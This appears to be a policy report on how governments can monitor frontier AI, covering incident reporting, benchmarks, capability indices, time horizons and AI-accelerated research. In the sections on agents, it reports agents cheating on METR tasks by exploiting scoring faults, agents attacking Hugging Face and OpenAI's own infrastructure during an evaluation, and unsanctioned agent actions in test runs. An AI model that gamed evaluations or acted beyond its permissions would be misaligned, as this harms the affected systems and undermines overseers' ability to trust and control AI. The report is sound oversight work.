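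A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so they offer more to learn from, but companies have little reason to publicise them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of models. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers following these practices would share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the National Security Agency.

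Voluntary reporting can work. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have sent reports of near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and the US aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A federal agency with no power to penalize AI developers can't offer them this incentive to report.

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan set out Britain's plan to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before parliament, to improve the identification and reporting of "serious incidents and near misses". Infosecurity Magazine describes the amendments as definite, but IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* says that the government was still considering how to do this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told IT Pro that the plan contained no new regulatory power, no timetable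 and no obligation on AI developers. Reporting might apply only to the "victims", the operators of essential services.

Her last point fits the bill's existing design. According to a ministerial answer of March 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bill concerns reports from providers of essential services to their regulators. A hospital can report that its appointment system failed, but it often can't tell that an agent caused the failure, let alone whose agent or why. If only hospitals reported, the government would often not learn the cause, even though the developer may have the complete log.

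Even a strict reporting deadline starts only when somebody notices the incident, so a 72-hour limit does little about an intrusion that nobody discovers for three months. Neal Swaelens, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal took months to be detected and disclosed. He argues that developers should have to monitor agents as they run, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

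### Models at work before their release

Most of these arrangements centre on release, but a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. If the best internal systems stay seven months ahead of public ones and the time horizon doubles every seven months, officials who look only at released products will see systems with half the time horizon of the best internal ones. If it doubles every four months, they will see less than a third.

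The gap matters because internal models can do damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, not working for customers. Developers also use unreleased models to build the next ones, which AISI called "an accelerating development" in its letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026, quoted in part in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

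British policy is poorly suited to this situation. In another answer in Parallel Parliament, from April 2026, Narayan said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". But no hospital or bank regulator is responsible when a developer runs a model on its own computers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of controls on internal use among ten gaps in British safeguards.

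California comes closest to requiring regular information about how developers use their models internally. Large developers there must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months, but the companies make these assessments themselves. Under the EU's notification rule, the Commission learns that a large model exists or is coming, but not what the developer's staff are doing with it.

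### Figures that only the company can check

Governments also depend on developers for figures about activity inside the companies, such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI on AI's role in their research. These figures could be too high or too low, because developers may want a high figure to impress investors and a low one to reassure regulators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and the same caution applies to companies' claims about their own work.

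An auditor could check such a figure by reading a random sample of the records. Suppose a company says that AI did most of the work on 40% of its research tasks. The auditor picks 100 of those tasks at random, reads their records and agrees with the company on 70. The corrected share is 28%, or roughly 24% to 32% allowing for sampling error. The auditor would also need to sample the other 60% of tasks, in case AI did most of the work on some of them too.

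### Voluntary or statutory access

Supporters of voluntary access can point to the 30 or more models that AISI had tested by January. A developer that trusts the institute may hand over an unprotected model and explain its weaknesses, while one facing a regulator may consult its lawyers first. But that figure excludes the models developers withheld, and a developer with a worrying result has the strongest reason to withhold a model. The Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither disclosure of incidents nor action when the government and the company disagree about safety.

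In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that the Commons committee later recommended a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and stop a release. Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also calls for a law on frontier AI, but warns that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

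Separating the testers from the regulator would only partly protect that trust, since developers would know that a bad result could still reach the regulator. Some developers may mind this less than the argument implies. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that in November Amodei proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

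A British law might not have prevented the September gap. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, but if the White House then told an American developer not to give that access, the developer would have to defy one government or delay its British release. The same condition would carry more weight coming from the EU because its market is much larger. A small country acting alone has little to bargain with, and would do better to join a larger group with shared rules or arrange to receive that group's results.

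According to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*, Narayan has said the government would consider requiring tests before deployment if existing mechanisms failed. Officials would need to define failure in advance, or the next 17-day gap will lead to a dispute over whether the mechanisms failed instead of to legislation. The case for compulsion is strongest for the few things developers are least likely to provide voluntarily: notice that a powerful model exists, prompt reports of incidents and near misses, and a right to test before sale. Developers could still share more by agreement. Parliament could also keep the decision reversible, as Collingridge advised, by making the law expire after three years unless it votes for renewal.

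## Tracking language models and multimodal models

Whether or not it has a legal right of access, a monitoring unit has to turn what it can see into a few numbers it can track from month to month. For language models, these are usually the computation used in training, test scores, indices that combine many tests, and the gap between open-weight and closed models. All of these measures have known biases, and officials who ignore those biases can mistake a change in the measurement for a change in AI.

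### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Analysts commonly estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's notification threshold. When a developer publishes neither figure, analysts use the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, and their estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

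For some years, training compute predicted capability fairly well because developers improved models mainly by training larger ones on more text. It now predicts capability less well. GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and was more capable, but probably took less compute to train. The research organisation Epoch AI explained in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model, which at the time brought larger gains for the same compute. Training compute also leaves out the computation models use while answering, which is greater for models that reason at length.

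An investigation at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. But if METR is right, an official who counted only chips would have missed the acceleration.

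Compute data are also getting worse. According to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Public estimates for the closed models of 2026 are hard to find.

World computing capacity is easier to track because chipmakers report sales. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total capacity limits how many large models the world can train and run, but it doesn't show how companies divide their chips between training and serving customers.

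### Benchmarks that stop working

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It becomes saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that this usually takes one to three years.

FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems, became saturated faster than most benchmarks. When Epoch launched its hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch.

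The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. The correction explains very little of the rise. If the original Tier 4 had the average share of errors and no model could score on a faulty problem, the early 5% would have been about 9% of the sound problems, still far below 97.6%.

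Safety tests saturate too. OpenAI introduced harder tests of whether its models produce forbidden content because the standard ones had become "relatively saturated". It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so error rates on these tests are far from typical of everyday use. A minister who compared the old and new figures might conclude that the models had become less safe.

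### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects that developers long used to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points for correct work. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the expected solution can pass a check that wrongly rejects other solutions, so a higher score at the top of the ranking may partly reflect better recall of the solutions.

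OpenAI audited only problems that models tended to fail. Checks that accept wrong solutions would mostly be found among problems the models passed, so the audit can't show how common such checks are.

Epoch began publishing reviews of benchmarks in October 2026. In one early batch of eight, reviewers rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate a general error rate, but these results justify checking for a review before quoting a score to parliament. Moritz Hardt, who wrote a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable (*He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

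Even sound benchmark questions can be unrepresentative of real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them, while real work is messier. Epoch's experience supports him. Weeks after declaring FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated, Epoch reported that it had given six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate that work.

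### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for the same model on 3 September, each from a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the puzzle to the model, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness ARC Prize uses for every developer's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of earlier play.

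Both figures are useful. Officials need the standard harness to compare developers or follow a trend, but its 62.7% greatly understates what a determined user could make the model do. Plotting 62.7% one month and 99.9% the next would be a mistake, because it would look like extraordinary progress.

Harnesses matter for programming as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best external harness raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model with only basic tools. Scores also depend on how much computation a model may use per answer. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used index only at its most expensive setting and tied with its rivals one setting down. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with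 the harness, effort setting and cost.

### Privately held tests

A government can avoid some of these problems by writing its own questions and keeping them secret. AISI has two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. In 2022 models scored lower than the biologists, but by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than them, or about 61% correct. The human baseline makes this result easier to explain to a minister, and the biology set could still measure further improvement.

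Outsiders can't check secret test questions for faults, and after the FrontierMath and SWE-bench audits nobody should assume there are none. Small test sets also give imprecise scores. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way on 280 questions, and about 15 on 43 questions. Some developers may also have access to a set that is hidden from the public. OpenAI funded much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and answers, though Epoch held some back.

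Sarma and colleagues suggest tests with new questions every month, or with questions that software generates afresh for each run. A unit that uses such tests should repeat some old questions each time, because otherwise it can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or easier questions.

Even a good private test covers only the situations its designers chose. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

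### How many tests become one scale

Each benchmark stays useful for only a year or two, so none can show progress over five years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that was originally used to compare pupils who sat different exams.

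The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point, and benchmarks with steep slopes saturate soonest.

In an invented example where every test has a slope of 0.1, an old test has difficulty 130 and a new one has difficulty 150. An early model scores 27% on the old test, which puts its capability at 120. A later model scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one, and both results put its capability at 150. The newest model takes only the new test and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 160. The early and newest models never took the same test, but the later model took both, so Epoch could place them 40 points apart. Real results don't fit this neatly, so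 Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best fit all the scores.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no natural unit, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. In Epoch's data, the smaller GPT-5 mini, also at its medium setting, has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, so either score alone would have given a very different impression of its ability.

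In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues note that this score was above the earlier trend but is a single data point. Epoch had just changed its statistical method to give better ranges for each score and to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It puts the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, so a ranking that places Astra above Opus 5.5 has more than a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

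Any faults in the benchmarks carry over to the index, which also needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks to tell strong models apart. On the old test in the example, models at 170 and 190 would score 98.2% and 99.8%, a difference of less than one question on a 43-question test.

A single number also can't show uneven abilities. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have had the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly addresses this by recalculating a model's capability from its scores in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. A security ministry should look at the cyber version first.

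Epoch also can't score models that it has no way to test. METR's finding about Anthropic used scores from three internal models that were better than any on sale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included.

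### The open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time since the best closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model does now. AISI's report, which covers models up to October 2025, gives a range of four to eight months, based on outside data. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart put the lag on cybersecurity tests at six to seven months. A government can use the lag to estimate how long it has before anyone can download a capability that a few companies now control.

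The measured lag of open-weight models depends on the test. It almost disappears on a saturated test, because all the models score close to 100%. It can also look too short on public tests if developers have tuned their open-weight models to those tests, so a unit should use private questions where it can.

The gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the best ECI score rises about 14 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of about eight points. If the pace doubled, the same lag would be a gap of about 16 points. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, so it doesn't include the months when only the company had the model.

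### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity, a measure of base models that laboratories normally keep secret. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. To calculate log-perplexity, the developer shows the base model text it hasn't seen, records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower value means better predictions.

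In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

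Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, which cover 13 models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI's help. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pretraining still yields gains.

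The text used for the test comes from OpenAI's own code, so later models might predict it better because they have trained on more code like it, without having improved as much at anything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the test uses little text and that the researcher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

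Perplexity also doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time developers taught models to reason step by step, and the best score on Epoch's index rose by more than 20 points. A government that relied on perplexity alone would have concluded that AI was not improving. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. He adds that no one knows how low perplexity can go, because some of any text is unpredictable, and that small improvements may matter more as models approach that limit.

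Comparing losses between companies is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another into 200 with an average of 1.2. The second model's total loss is 240 against 250, so it predicted the passage better despite its higher loss per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this problem. The companies would still need a common text that none of them had trained on, and a public institute could supply one. Other laboratories' figures were not available as of 23 November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

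### Generated speech, images and video

A monitoring unit has to track what multimodal models understand as well as what they produce. Epoch, for instance, tests whether models can spot mistakes in partly assembled furniture, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that they have become much better at it. Indices that rely mostly on text can miss this kind of progress.

The risk of fraud and impersonation depends on whether people can still tell generated media from real media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 studies and found that people identified fakes correctly about 62% of the time for sound, 57% for video and 53% for images. None of these results was reliably better than guessing. In a Microsoft experiment, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), about 12,500 people judged whether pictures were real or generated.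 They were right 62% of the time and did better with portraits than with landscapes.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure matters more for telephone fraud, because the victim is trying to tell whether the caller is, say, their daughter, and probably isn't considering whether the voice is synthetic.

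All three studies predate the generators of 2026, so they probably overstate how well people would spot fakes now. Their participants also knew that some of the material was fake, which people answering the phone usually don't know.

A monitoring unit that tests whether people can recognise cloned voices should record missed clones and false alarms separately rather than as a single accuracy figure, because a listener who calls every voice fake will catch every clone. Suppose a listener flags 60% of cloned voices but also 40% of real ones, and one call in a thousand is a clone. Of every thousand calls, the listener would flag about 400, and on average fewer than one of those would be a clone. The unit should repeat the same test with new voice generators at fixed intervals, using telephone-quality sound and the country's own languages. It should also record how many seconds of someone's speech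 a convincing clone requires and how much it costs to make. Running automatic detectors on the same recordings would show whether banks can rely on them once people can't hear the difference.

### A small set of indicators

A unit with a handful of staff could maintain the following series. It should save the old questions and harness settings so that it can rerun an earlier model when a test changes, and it should introduce a harder test well before the best score reaches 90%.

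| Indicator | When to update it | Known bias |
|---|---|---|
| World computing capacity, and training compute where developers must report it | Every quarter | Understates progress when developers get more from the same computation |
| Private tests with a human baseline, run with a standard harness and with the best available one | At each major release | The standard harness understates what skilled users can achieve; small sets are imprecise |
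| ECI with its range, and its domain versions | Every month | Misses internal models; favours tasks that a computer can mark |
| Open-weight lag on private tests | Every quarter | Leaves out the time closed models spend inside the company |
| Log-perplexity per character on a common hidden text, if developers agree to it | At each new base model | Misses gains from later training and from reasoning |
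| Missed fakes and false alarms for speech, images and video | Every six months | Participants expect fakes, so they do better than the public would |

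## Tracking AI agents

A model that answers single questions well can still go wrong hours into a task, so agents need separate measures. The best known is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because benchmark scores reveal little about what a system can do in practice. It measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

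### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which would take a person from a few seconds to more than 16 hours each. Every task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks, with the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three engineers finish a task in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, its length is 30 minutes, the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

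Next, the agent tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The number α rises with the agent's general ability, and β determines how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. In an invented example, an agent's odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, which corresponds to a β of about 0.69:

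| Time a person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A hospital might want 99% reliability, and on the same curve the agent is that reliable only on tasks of about 1.2 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation publishes no 99% figure because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

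The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is often wider than in the example. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The model's odds of success fell by only about a third each time task length doubled, so tasks had to be far shorter for the odds to reach 4 to 1, or 80%.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work, much as radioactive atoms decay. Under that assumption, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but it evidently failed many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. Ord mentions that simple spatial reasoning is quick for people but hard for AI systems.

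An AI agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. People misread this as the time an agent can run unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They also misread it as a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, when the chance varies widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with one particular task may therefore see it succeed every time or never.

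The people METR timed were new to each project, and someone who knew the project would have been faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

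The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. In a pseudonymous re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so officials can rely more on the trend than on any single horizon.

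### When the tasks run out

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

METR soon had too few long tasks for precise estimates. In February it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks are scarce and that METR more often has to guess how long they take humans. Cotra still took the result as a sign that her January forecast, a median of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, had been too low. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, was more cautious, noting that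 the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating made the problem worse. An agent cheats when it gets a passing mark without doing the work as intended, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring. In June, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

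For example, suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if testers count the cheats as failures, 50% if they discard them and 70% if they accept them. Because the curve is fitted to so few long tasks, differences of this size can change the estimated time horizon greatly. No single rule is clearly right, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, but an employer would still reject the work. Officials should ask for the horizon under each rule and, separately, for the rate of cheating.

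METR published its next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

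The longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons. But the times humans need for these tasks are estimates, so the new time horizons probably depend more on estimates than the old ones did.

### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI now publishes figures from its researchers' daily work, which is less tidy than METR's tasks. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

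The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports that success rates between August and October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

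A curve of the type METR uses, fitted to OpenAI's results for its two task-length bands, gives rough time horizons if each band is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon grows from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each fit is crude because it uses only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well below the task lengths that the bands cover. Still, they show how OpenAI can report that success on long tasks has at least doubled while a user who needs reliable results notices little change.

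Naam used a longer set of OpenAI's data and also arrived at an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes. He compares these with horizons predicted from the models' scores on capability indices, which are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may work up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave the predicted horizons three to four times as long.

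Success rates on real work can also understate improvement, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and may choose harder four-hour tasks as agents improve. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, so a monitoring unit should track both measures.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

If agents speed up the development of their successors, governments will have less time to respond than past trends suggest. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Work that Claude "leads" is one level below full autonomy, and people still supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a different rater might have produced a different share.

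OpenAI's September report gave 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, and the figure of 5.7 in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is the same kind of measure. Both measure agents' working time, not discoveries. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produced 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power by then, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate.

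METR's investigation at Anthropic came closer to measuring the pace itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

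Staff using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate and a doubling could both be roughly true. If half of the work on a new model went 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. The estimate also comes from informal polls and interviews, and people can misjudge their own productivity.

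The evidence does not yet establish a sustained doubling. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models were yet producing two years of progress in one. Estimates have risen since. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that Cotra now thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

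Other explanations are possible. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but spending also covers staff, data and computing power for experiments, so the two findings could both be true.

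Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the matter, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. However, METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and used it.

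METR's estimate is nevertheless the best available, and a government would be unwise to plan as if the pace had stayed the same. The estimate covers one company over one year, on tests that a computer can mark. The 20 November results suggest that models still lack much of the judgment needed to choose research directions, which might slow the next round of gains. Officials could learn more from a repeat of the measurement at Anthropic in six months and from the same measurement at OpenAI and Google.

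### Incidents as data

METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face also found that OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July the company shut down a service it used for training, and that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

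About 58% of the agents in the evaluation joined the attack. Because the agents were in contact with one another, the attack is closer to a single event than to 700 independent decisions, so the figure does not mean that any such agent has a 58% chance of attacking someone.

The UK AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the test conditions probably lies between about 4.5% and 14%. That rate doesn't carry over to an office where agents have other tasks and fewer permissions.

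A count of incidents can be misleading without the number of runs, tasks or hours over which they occurred. Suppose a country records two serious agent incidents in the first half of a year and six in the second, while agents' working time grows from one million hours to ten million. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 0.6 incidents per million hours. Emergency teams need the count because they have to deal with all six incidents whatever the rate, while a regulator judging whether agents have become safer needs the rate.

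Incident counts also rise when detection improves, so a developer that starts reading its agents' logs may look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Officials should therefore record how each incident was discovered and how long that took, along with the model, its permissions, which safeguards were on, and roughly how many similar runs ended without trouble.

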